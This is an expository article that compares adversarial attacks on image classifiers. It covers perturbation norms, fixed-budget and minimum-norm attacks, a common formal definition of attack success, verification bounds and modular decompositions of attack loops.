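# Comparing adversarial attacks on image classifiers within a common formal framework

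## Adversarial examples and why attacks are hard to compare

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "horse" or "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the network returns a wrong label, often with no difference that a person can see. In a famous example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A network that had labelled the original photograph correctly then labelled the altered one a gibbon.

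The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. It classes the attacks as "evasion", which alters the input but not the model, as opposed to "poisoning", which tampers with training. Its glossary entry sets no limit on the size of the modification, so painting a cat over the horse would qualify. Because comparing attacks requires a limit, x* will count as an adversarial example from here on only if it meets the attacker's goal within the allowed change, where x* = x + δ is the attacked image and the *perturbation* δ is the change that the attacker adds to the original image x.

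Researchers mostly use these attacks to measure how robust a model is. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a successful attack proves a perturbation of that size is enough to fool the model, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better one might have succeeded. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on 100% of the images. Criminals seem to get by with simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the evasive samples were made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimised perturbations.

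### From an image to a gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels has hw brightness values, and a colour picture has 3hw, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. Software usually scales these values to between 0 and 1, which makes the image a vector x in [0,1]^d, where d is the number of values. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The attacked image must also stay in [0,1]^d, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white.

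The network computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities using p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and the label is the class with the highest logit and therefore the highest probability. Suppose a three-class network gives a picture of a horse logits of 2.0 for horse, 1.0 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The probabilities are then about 66%, 24% and 10%, and the label is "horse". If a perturbation changes the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, horse falls to about 37%, cat rises to about 50%, and the label changes to "cat". The *margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. In this example it falls from 1.0 to −0.3. A negative margin means that the network misclassifies the image.

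Training needs a single number, the *loss*, that measures how wrong the network is. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example it rises from 0.42 to 0.99. An attack can raise the loss considerably without changing the predicted label, because with ten classes the correct one may still have the highest probability at only 37%.

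A gradient measures how fast the loss changes in response to a small change in each quantity it depends on. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, adjusting them to reduce the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which has one entry for every value in the image. A large positive entry means that increasing that value slightly would raise the loss quickly. Backpropagation computes either gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, which together count as two *queries*.

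Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. If the model's output is a weighted sum of n input values, and the attacker shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. For an image with 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a shift of 8/255 (about 0.03), the output moves by about 0.96, which would remove nearly all of the 1.0 margin in the horse example. Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly under adversarial perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of that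 noise's standard deviation.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation δ with ℓp norms. For p ≥ 1, the norm is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. ℓ0 counts the nonzero entries of δ and is not strictly a norm. The table below applies the four common measures to two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image. One changes a single value from 0 to 1, and the other changes every value by 8/255.

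| Norm | What it measures | One value changed by 1 | All 3,072 values changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | How many values change | 1 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | 1 | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 1 | 0.03 |

The norm determines which of the two is smaller. Under ℓ∞, the change to every value is about thirty times smaller than the change to one value, but under the other three norms it is larger. The *budget* ε, the largest perturbation that an evaluation allows, therefore has meaning only for a specified norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the customary budgets for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1. The perturbation in the right-hand column just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but it is more than three times the ℓ2 budget and eight times the ℓ1 budget.

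The counting norm has variants. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, whereas counting each value separately would give three. They also concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly. The norms are popular because they are easy to compute and earlier papers used them.

### Goals and access

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular label the attacker chose in advance. Biggio and Roli call these goals "error-generic" and "error-specific" in *Wild Patterns* (2017), their history of the field. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner report each targeted result for a randomly chosen class, the easiest class and the hardest class. A targeted success rate is difficult to interpret without knowing which of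 these it refers to.

The other big assumption is what the attacker can see. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. The NIST definition also includes the training data, although computing a gradient requires only the architecture and weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's output. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses the usual division of black-box attacks into *score-based* attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, and *decision-based* attacks, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Scores show whether a small change has helped even when the label stays the same. Because a label alone gives no sign of progress until it changes, decision-based attacks usually start from an image that already has a wrong label and work back towards the original.

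Black-box access is closer to what an outsider would have, but white-box attacks remain the standard tool for evaluation because testers want to know how the model performs in the worst case.

### Three families with loose borders

From here on, "gradient-based attacks" means attacks that step along the gradient of a loss while keeping the perturbation within a fixed budget ε. Such an attack succeeds on an image if it finds a wrong label within ε and fails otherwise.

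Optimisation-based attacks minimise the size of the perturbation. For each image, they return a distance, which is the size of the smallest change they found that alters the label.

Search-based attacks query the classifier for its outputs without using its internal gradients. They try candidate changes and keep those that help, or they infer a promising direction from how the outputs change.

These names are for convenience, and the literature does not agree on them. Most optimisation-based attacks use gradients at every step, so the first two families work in nearly the same way and differ mainly in what they hold fixed. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, merges the two into one category, while *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists them separately. Vassilev and colleagues put well-known attacks of both kinds under "optimization-based methods".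 Search also overlaps with these families. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes black-box attacks that have no access to the gradient, but estimate it by changing one coordinate at a time and observing the output, and then follow that estimate.

### A short history

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. Two groups independently introduced gradient methods in 2013.

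One of them was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. Their attack uses gradient descent to lower the classifier's score for the true class while staying within a set distance of the original. With a limit on the total change in grey level (an ℓ1 constraint), they made a simple classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade a linear model. Neural networks looked much more robust in the same test, but this was because the gradient was close to zero far from the decision boundary, so the descent stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the file towards known harmless ones, many of the stalled attacks succeeded.

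The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial example". They instead fixed the label they wanted and searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would produce it, using the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to find approximate solutions. In their best-known demonstration, the image network AlexNet labelled a series of barely altered photographs "ostrich". The split between attacks with a fixed budget and attacks that minimise the perturbation therefore dates from the first year.

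L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method was fast enough to run during training, which made *adversarial training* practical. In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples along with ordinary images. On handwritten digits, this cut one network's error rate under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

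Many more attacks appeared after that. The table of attacks in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) has 29 entries. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, though that figure covers the whole field, including poisoning and attacks on chatbots.

### Why the headline figures do not line up

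Papers that introduce a new attack nearly always report that it beats older ones. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object that each paper uses a different experimental set-up, and that the results are therefore too optimistic and sometimes biased.

The results reported in two of the founding papers cannot establish which attack is stronger. Szegedy and colleagues report that an average distortion of 0.062 reduced a simple softmax classifier of handwritten digits to 0% accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues report an error rate of 99.9% on the same general type of classifier, with ε = 0.25. The first figure is a root-mean-square change per pixel, and the second is a maximum change per pixel. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.25, about four times the first figure, so the older attack seems stronger by this measure. But it solves an optimisation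 problem several times for each image, while the newer attack computes a single gradient. The two groups also trained their own models, and one attacked training images while the other attacked test images.

Later papers differ in the same ways. The choice of model matters because an attack may do well against one defence and badly against another. Papers on fixed-budget attacks tend to report a success rate at one value of ε or the *robust accuracy*, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack. Papers on minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, tend to report its mean or median size. Neither measure can be calculated from the other. A single budget can mislead even when every paper uses it. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model that leads at one ε may trail at a larger one.

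Computation is hard to equalise because one "iteration" may take a single query in one attack and several in another. Results also depend on the implementation. Cinà and colleagues found that the APGD attack ranked among the best in its original implementation and among the worst in a popular software library. The library's version defaulted to five random starts instead of the original's one, so it used up its allowed queries before trying the smaller budgets.

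## One formal problem behind the attacks

Attacks differ in their norms, budgets and methods, but nearly all of them search for an image that is valid, close to the original and wrongly classified. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) expressed this search as a single formal problem in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They took its structure from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets its requirements.

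A verification problem has a system S, an environment E and a specification φ of correct behaviour. The question is whether S, operating in E, satisfies φ, written S ∥ E ⊨ φ. For a lift, the controller is the system, the passengers pressing buttons are the environment, and the specification might be that the doors never open between floors. Dreossi and colleagues treat the neural network as the system, the attacker as its environment and robustness as the specification. An attack is then a search for one thing the environment can do that violates the specification.

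### The three constraints

Their Definition 1 starts from an image x and asks for an image x* that satisfies three constraints:

1. **Admissibility:** x* ∈ X̃, where X̃ is the set of images the attacker may submit.
2. **Distance:** D(μ(x, x*), α) holds. Here μ measures how far apart the two images are, and α limits that distance. In most attacks this is simply ‖δ‖p ≤ α.
3. **Target behaviour:** A(x, x*, β) holds, meaning that the attacker has changed the model's behaviour by at least β.

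If such an x* exists, the model has failed at x. The definition is local, because it concerns one image at a time. Researchers compute figures such as robust accuracy by applying it to many images and counting the failures.

Definition 2 turns this yes-or-no question into an optimisation problem. The attacker either minimises α, to find the closest image that changes the model's behaviour, or maximises β, to find the image that changes its behaviour most. The other parameter has to stay fixed. If α had no limit, the attacker could submit any image, and if no change in behaviour were required, the attacker could minimise α by leaving the image unchanged.

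The admissible set X̃ is usually [0,1]^d, though it should be smaller because an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per value. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round the result afterwards, which slightly weakens the attack. The set can also encode more specific limits. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives each value its own lower and upper bound. Setting both bounds to the original value outside one region of a picture restricts the attacker to that region. Other attackers alter a description of a scene, such as the positions of the objects in it, and use graphics software to draw the picture, so X̃ contains only images that the software can produce.

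### Six attacks in the same form

The six attacks below include the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues and the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Like the L-BFGS attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which broke defensive distillation, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that produces any new label.

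The fifth entry is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as min over θ of E[max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ are the network's weights and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The outer minimisation trains the network against the attack, which is the inner maximisation. The sixth, expectation over transformation, looks for images that still fool the model after rotation or rescaling.

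In the table, f(x) is the label the model gives to x, y is the correct label, t is the attacker's chosen label and L is the loss. For expectation over transformation, g is a random transformation, d is a distance and P_t is the probability that the model gives to t.

| Attack | Distance constraint | Target behaviour | Fixed in advance | Optimised | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
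| L-BFGS | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ α | f(x*) = t | t | α, minimised | Gradient of the loss for t |
| Fast gradient sign | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ α | L(x*, y) ≥ β | α = ε | β, maximised on a linear approximation | y and one loss gradient |
| Carlini–Wagner | ‖δ‖p ≤ α, with p = 0, 2 or ∞ | f(x*) = t | t | α, minimised | Logits and their gradients |
| DeepFool | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ α | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Nothing further | α, minimised | Logits and their gradients |
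| Inner maximisation | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ α | L(x*, y) ≥ β | α = ε | β, maximised | y and a loss gradient at every step |
| Expectation over transformation | E[d(g(x*), g(x))] ≤ α | E[log P_t(g(x*))] ≥ β | α = ε, t and the distribution of g | β, maximised | Gradients and the distribution of g |

The table leaves out admissibility because it hardly varies. The L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner problems and expectation over transformation all require x* to stay in [0,1]^d. The published problem for DeepFool and the formula for the fast gradient sign method omit this requirement, so an implementation has to add it.

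Carlini and Wagner's target behaviour is f(x*) = t. Because this condition is hard to optimise directly, they replace it with a function of the logits that is zero or less exactly when the label is t. An optional parameter κ requires the logit of t to exceed every other class's logit by a given margin. It serves the same purpose as β in Definition 1, although they set κ to zero for their main attacks.

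Dreossi and colleagues describe the fast gradient sign method inconsistently. Their summary table groups it with L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner, in a row whose target behaviour is f(x*) = y for a chosen wrong label y, but in the text they call it non-targeted. The text is correct for the original method, x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where y is now the correct label. This moves the image away from its correct class without aiming at any other. The mix-up may come from Carlini and Wagner, who restate the method as x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), which is a targeted variant because it has a minus sign and uses a target label t.

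Search-based attacks fit the same formal problem. An attacker who sees only probabilities or labels is looking for an x* that satisfies the same three constraints, but has less information to find it with. The summary table is a little muddled here too. In some attacks, the attacker first trains a substitute model and hopes that the result carries over to the real one. For these, the table lists success on the substitute as part of the target behaviour, although the substitute is only a means of getting a wrong label from the real model.

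### Images that survive a change of view

Early adversarial examples often lost their effect when someone rotated or shifted the picture, as Wiyatno and colleagues note. This matters for a printed photograph or a physical object, because a camera never sees it from exactly the same position twice. Expectation over transformation comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Anish Athalye and colleagues. Instead of asking for a high probability of the target label on one image, they ask for a high average log-probability over many transformed versions of it:

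maximise E[log P_t(g(x*))] subject to E[d(g(x*), g(x))] < ε and x* ∈ [0,1]^d.

The average runs over transformations g drawn from a distribution that the attacker chooses. For flat images, g can rescale the image, rotate it or add random noise. For solid objects, g includes rendering the object from a given viewpoint, and the attacker optimises the pattern on the object's surface. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed such objects and fooled classifiers from a wide range of angles. The distance constraint also uses the transformed images, since those are what an observer would compare.

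Taking the logarithm favors candidates that work consistently across angles. Suppose an attacker tests two candidates from ten angles. The first gives the target label a probability of 0.9 from nine angles and 0.001 from the tenth, for an average log-probability of about −0.79. The second gives it 0.6 from every angle and scores about −0.51, so the attacker prefers it. However, a good average doesn't guarantee success from every angle, since the first candidate would meet a threshold of −0.8 despite failing from one of the ten.

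No one can compute the exact expectation for a realistic range of views, so attackers estimate it. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a software library that averages the model's predictions and gradients over a set number of random transformations. With 30 transformations, each step of an attack requires 30 forward and 30 backward passes instead of one of each. The same averaging helps against defences that randomly transform incoming images.

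### One distance behind two problems

Every attack in the table except expectation over transformation takes one of two forms, and both depend on the same quantity. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) calls the form for fixed-budget attacks "max-loss" and the form for minimum-norm attacks "min-radius".

Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the attack on x succeed. An attack with budget ε can succeed exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. If r(x) is larger than ε, no suitable image exists within the budget. If it is not, the smallest successful perturbation already fits. (This counts a tie between the correct class and another as a success, as Liang and colleagues do. Otherwise the attacker might need to go slightly beyond r(x).)

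For example, a toy classifier takes two-pixel images, computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8, and answers "horse" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.7. Under ℓ∞, the most damaging perturbation of size ε lowers both pixels by ε, which reduces the score to 0.7 − 7ε. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.08 fails because the score is still 0.14, while one with ε = 0.12 succeeds by lowering it to −0.14. A minimum-norm attack finds the smallest ε at which the score reaches zero, r(x) = 0.1. Under ℓ2, the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero changes the pixels by −0.084 and −0.112, so r(x) = 0.14.

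A perfect fixed-budget attack could therefore find r(x) by binary search over budgets. Ten halvings would narrow the search interval by a factor of about a thousand. A single run of a perfect minimum-norm attack would give the result at every budget.

The same relationship holds for a whole set of images. Scionis and colleagues define robust accuracy at ε as the share of images for which r(x) > ε. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, where the zero belongs to an image the model gets wrong without any attack. Accuracy is 80% on the original images, 40% at a budget of 0.03 and 20% at 0.05, and the median distance is 0.02. Papers on fixed-budget attacks and papers on minimum-norm attacks report different summaries of the same distances.

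Exact solvers would therefore find the same images breakable at a given budget, provided that they use the same criterion for success. Cross-entropy does not quite meet that condition. With ten classes, a wrong label is possible once the loss reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, but it is certain only above ln 10, or about 2.30. For example, the budget might allow two candidates. The first gives the correct class 37% and each of the others 7%, so its loss is 0.99 but the label is still correct. The second gives the correct class 47% and one wrong class 50%, so the label is wrong even though the loss is only 0.76. A perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would choose the first and miss a successful attack. This cannot happen to an attack that minimises the margin, because the margin reaches zero exactly where the label changes.

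In practice, the larger problem is that attacks are not exact. Liang and colleagues explain that the max-loss form is hard because a neural network's loss has many local peaks, while the min-radius form has a highly nonlinear constraint. Exact solutions are available only for small networks of certain types. Szegedy and colleagues note that their method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), but a neural network's loss generally is not.

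Liang and colleagues also measured how many steps two attacks, APGD and FAB, took to find their best results. APGD maximises the loss, while FAB minimises the distance. Both belong to AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. The number of steps varied widely across 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AutoAttack's default limits often stopped the search too early, and even the experiment's longer limits, 500 steps for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, were sometimes too short.

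Inexact attacks of both kinds can only overestimate a model's robustness. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance at least as large as r(x), and a fixed-budget attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. If an attack reports 0.035 for the image whose true distance is 0.02, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 appears to be 60% instead of 40%. So when two correctly implemented attacks with the same goal, norm and budget give different results for a model, at least one of them has failed to find an adversarial example that exists.

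### Two objectives at once

Cinà and colleagues combine both forms in AttackBench. They write the attacker's problem as

minimise (L(x + δ, y; θ), ‖δ‖p) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

Here L is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong, the reverse of a training loss. An attacker wants both L and the perturbation to be small, but a larger perturbation can usually lower L further, so there is a set of best compromises instead of a single best answer. For the toy classifier, with the score as L, these compromises lie on the line L = 0.7 − 7ε. A fixed-budget attack chooses the point on the line at its budget, while a minimum-norm attack chooses the point where the line crosses zero. L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner minimise a weighted sum of the two objectives and adjust the weight to get as close to that crossing as they can.

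This also shows that exact solvers for the two problems can return different images. With a budget of 0.12, the fixed-budget attack returns an image with a score of −0.14, well inside the "cat" region, while the minimum-norm attack stops at the boundary. Demontis and colleagues call the first a maximum-confidence attack and the second a minimum-distance attack. They prefer maximum confidence for attacking a model indirectly through a substitute, since an image that barely fools one model may well fail to fool another. Comparing perturbation sizes would favour the minimum-distance attack, even though both attacks solved their own problems exactly.

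### Wrong compared with what?

The target-behaviour constraint conceals another choice. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers compare the model's answer on the changed image, f(x*), with three different things. Writing c for the function that gives an image's true class, an attack may succeed when:

- f(x*) ≠ f(x), so the model has changed its own prediction;
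- f(x*) ≠ c(x), so its answer differs from the true class of the original image; or
- f(x*) ≠ c(x*), so its answer differs from the true class of the changed image.

All three are equivalent if the model classifies x correctly and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. Most work on images assumes both conditions.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on whether success means departing from the true class or from the model's original prediction. The two definitions differ when the model misclassifies the unperturbed image. Suppose that it labels a photograph of a horse "cat". Under the first definition, the attack has already succeeded with no perturbation. Under the second, the attacker still has to change the label, and a perturbation that corrects it to "horse" counts as a success. DeepFool uses the second definition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged their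 distances over whole test sets, including one on which the network CaffeNet had an error rate of 42.6%. For the misclassified images, their measure of robustness is the distance to a different label, which may be the correct one.

The predicates can also give different results for a perfect classifier. Diochnos and colleagues study strings of bits and measure an attack by the number of bits it flips. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when bits 1, 5 and 8 are all on, and the classifier has learned exactly this rule. If all three are on, flipping one changes the classifier's answer to "no", which is now correct. Under the first two predicates, this is a successful attack. The average number of flips needed under these predicates, by Diochnos and colleagues' formula |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) for a rule with |h| bits, is 1.625. Under the third predicate, no attack can succeed, because the classifier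 is never wrong.

The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the classifier says "yes" only when 20 particular bits are on, but the true answer depends on only two of them being on. Changing the classifier's prediction takes about ten flips on average, so it seems robust, but making it wrong takes no more than three on average. The attacker only has to turn on the two bits that matter. The true answer is then "yes", but the classifier still says "no" unless the other 18 happen to be on.

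Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the model's prediction with the true class of the changed image. Of the three predicates, only this one guarantees that the model has made a mistake, but for photographs it would require a person to label every attacked image. Benchmarks use the original label instead and rely on a small budget to keep the true class the same. That seems safe for a change of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a much larger ε of 0.25 for handwritten digits, arguing that the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the result. Minimum-norm attacks have no fixed budget, so on a very robust model the smallest change that alters the prediction might also alter what a person sees, and it would still count as a success.

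### From "there exists" to "for all"

Attackers try to show that a suitable image exists. Verifiers try to show that none does. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe their aim as proving that small perturbations cannot cause a correctly classified input to be misclassified. With the model's own prediction as the reference, the two claims are:

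- **Attack:** there exists an x* that is admissible, lies within α of x and has f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- **Verification:** for all x* that are admissible and lie within α of x, f(x*) = f(x).

Each is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true for any image and α. Dreossi and colleagues write the second version by putting "for all x*" inside the target-behaviour constraint. Taken literally, that would require the model to give every possible image the same label. The "for all" has to cover only the images that meet the first two constraints.

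A successful attack at budget ε proves that r(x) ≤ ε, and a successful verification proves that r(x) > ε. A failed attack proves neither, and a failed verification may not either, since many verifiers replace the network with a simpler approximation and can fail to confirm a guarantee that holds. Running both on the same images gives lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. For example, if a verifier certifies 30% of the images and an attack breaks 50%, robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. This gap can be hard to close for large networks. Katz and colleagues found that existing automated verification techniques did not scale to them.

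### What the formalisation leaves out

The three constraints separate an attacker's goals well. They show that L-BFGS and DeepFool both minimise an ℓ2 distance but define success differently, or that two success rates use different admissible sets. But the constraints may be too flexible. To include a method that looks for a varied set of adversarial examples, Dreossi and colleagues let μ measure the distance between those examples, and they maximise α. This fits the notation, but α no longer limits how far an attacked image may be from the original, and Definition 2 describes the attacker only as minimising α.

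Definition 1 does not specify how an attack searches for a perturbation or how long the search takes. The fast gradient sign method and the inner maximisation have nearly identical entries in the table, although the first takes a single step and the second is usually solved with many. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack on the same CIFAR-10 network and found perturbations of almost the same average size, 2.3% and 2.4% of the length of the image vector, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

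The definition also omits the attacker's access to the model, and Dreossi and colleagues describe white-box and black-box attackers separately. Demontis and colleagues include access by making the attacker's objective depend explicitly on what the attacker knows about the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights.

The definition also doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed. Diochnos and colleagues make the same point about their own definitions, which require only that a nearby image with some property exists, even if finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. They suggest considering only attackers who can finish in a reasonable time, as cryptography researchers often do. For image attacks, the nearest equivalent is a limit on queries. Two attacks with the same three constraints and the same number of queries can still get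 very different results because they search differently.

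## Splitting an attack into interchangeable parts

The formal problem does not specify how an attacker searches for a suitable image. Many attacks have been published, but most repeat the same short loop, and a new attack often changes only one or two lines of that loop.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives such a loop for gradient-based attacks. The version below adds an acceptance test to cover search-based attacks too.

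```
1   current ← start(x)
    repeat until the query limit is reached:
2       output ← query(model, current)
3       score ← evaluate(output, current)
4       direction ← choose_direction(score, output)
5       candidate ← current + step_size × direction
6       candidate ← project(candidate)
7       if accept(candidate): current ← candidate
8   return choose(all images visited)
```

The output at line 2 is a set of logits, a set of probabilities or just a label, depending on the attacker's access. Line 3 turns this output into a loss or a simple comparison, such as whether the label is wrong. At line 4, a white-box attacker runs a backward pass to get the gradient, while other attackers pick a direction at random or infer one from earlier outputs. Line 6 returns the candidate to the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget, it does this by clipping each value to within ε of the original and to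 between 0 and 1. Gradient-based attacks usually accept every candidate at line 7. A search-based attack has to query the model with the candidate before deciding whether to accept it, but it can reuse the result at line 2 of the next round.

The toy classifier from the previous section computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 and labels an image "horse" if the score is positive. The original image, (0.5, 0.5), has a score of 0.7.

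- A gradient-based attack with ε = 0.12 and a step size of 0.08 lowers both pixels to 0.42, for a score of 0.14. The next step takes them to 0.34, which is outside the budget, so line 6 moves them back to 0.38. The score is now −0.14 and the label is "cat".
- An optimisation-based attack such as DeepFool has no budget. It divides the score by the length of the gradient, 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, and moves that far straight towards the boundary. It arrives at (0.416, 0.388), where the score is zero.
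- A score-based search with ε = 0.12 tries raising x₁ by 0.12. The score rises to 1.06, so it rejects the change. Lowering x₂ by 0.12 gives 0.22 and lowering x₁ as well gives −0.14, so it accepts both. It has found the same image as the gradient-based attack.
- A decision-based search starts from an image that is already a "cat", such as (0.2, 0.2), and moves halfway to the original. The label at (0.35, 0.35) is still "cat", so it accepts. Halfway again, at (0.425, 0.425), the label is "horse", so it rejects the candidate and tries a shorter step.

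Line 8 returns the best image found, which is often not the last one. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, returned the last image in all four of the most widely used Python attack libraries, so a library reported failure whenever an earlier image had fooled the model but the last one had not. Which image is best depends on the type of attack. A minimum-norm attack should return the closest successful image. A fixed-budget attack should return the image with the most damaging loss among those that succeeded, because a high cross-entropy alone does not guarantee a wrong label.

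### Three ways to divide the loop

Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, divide an attack into an optimisation problem and a method for solving it. They build the problem from three measures. Specificity is how close the model's output is to what the attacker wants, imperceptibility is how noticeable the perturbation is, and scope is the set of images on which the same perturbation has to work. A typical combination is

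minimise (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, tᵢ) + γ‖δ‖p,

where tᵢ is the output the attacker wants for image xᵢ, and γ sets how much the size of the perturbation counts. Here L is low when the attacker gets that output. With N = 1, this is an ordinary attack on one image. With N equal to the size of a training set, it looks for a "universal" perturbation that works on many images at once. Replacing the γ term with the constraint ‖δ‖p ≤ ε gives a fixed-budget attack, and Assion and colleagues note that a suitable γ leads to similar or even identical solutions. Specificity and imperceptibility correspond to the target behaviour and distance in Dreossi and colleagues' definition. Scope has no counterpart there, because that definition concerns one image at a time.

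To show that the parts are replaceable, Assion and colleagues altered an existing attack on models that label every pixel of a street scene. The original attack could make pedestrians disappear from the model's output. By changing only the desired output, they made the pedestrians appear larger there instead, which could mislead a car about how far away they are. They also made an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. This changed the attack more than replacing one norm with another would, because the attacked image no longer had the form x + δ. Their sample pictures of both attacks show that the new combinations can work, but not how often.

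The software library *secml* (2019) uses a similar division. A user can turn a white-box attack into a black-box one by replacing the gradient-based solver with a gradient-free one, without redefining the problem.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides query-based black-box attacks into four blocks: initialisation, query, perturbation generation and acceptance check. It fits 29 attacks into this scheme. Score-based and decision-based attacks have separate modules because they start on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so blocks with the same name have largely different contents. A third pipeline, for attacks that run on a substitute model, uses gradients and has no acceptance check.

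*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) splits white-box attacks into a "surface", which turns information from the model into a direction, and a "traveler", which changes the image. The table shows roughly how the three schemes correspond to the loop.

| Line of the loop | Problem and method | Surface and traveler | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Method | Traveler: random start | Initialisation |
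| 2. Query | Input to the attack | Surface: model's derivatives | Query |
| 3. Evaluate | Problem: the three measures | Surface: loss | Perturbation generation |
| 4. Choose direction | Method | Surface: saliency map and norm | Perturbation generation |
| 5. Step | Method | Traveler: optimiser | Update after the acceptance check |
| 6. Project | Problem: constraints | Traveler: clipping or change of variables | Perturbation generation |
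| 7. Accept | Method | No separate part | Acceptance check |
| 8. Return | No separate part | No separate part | No separate part |

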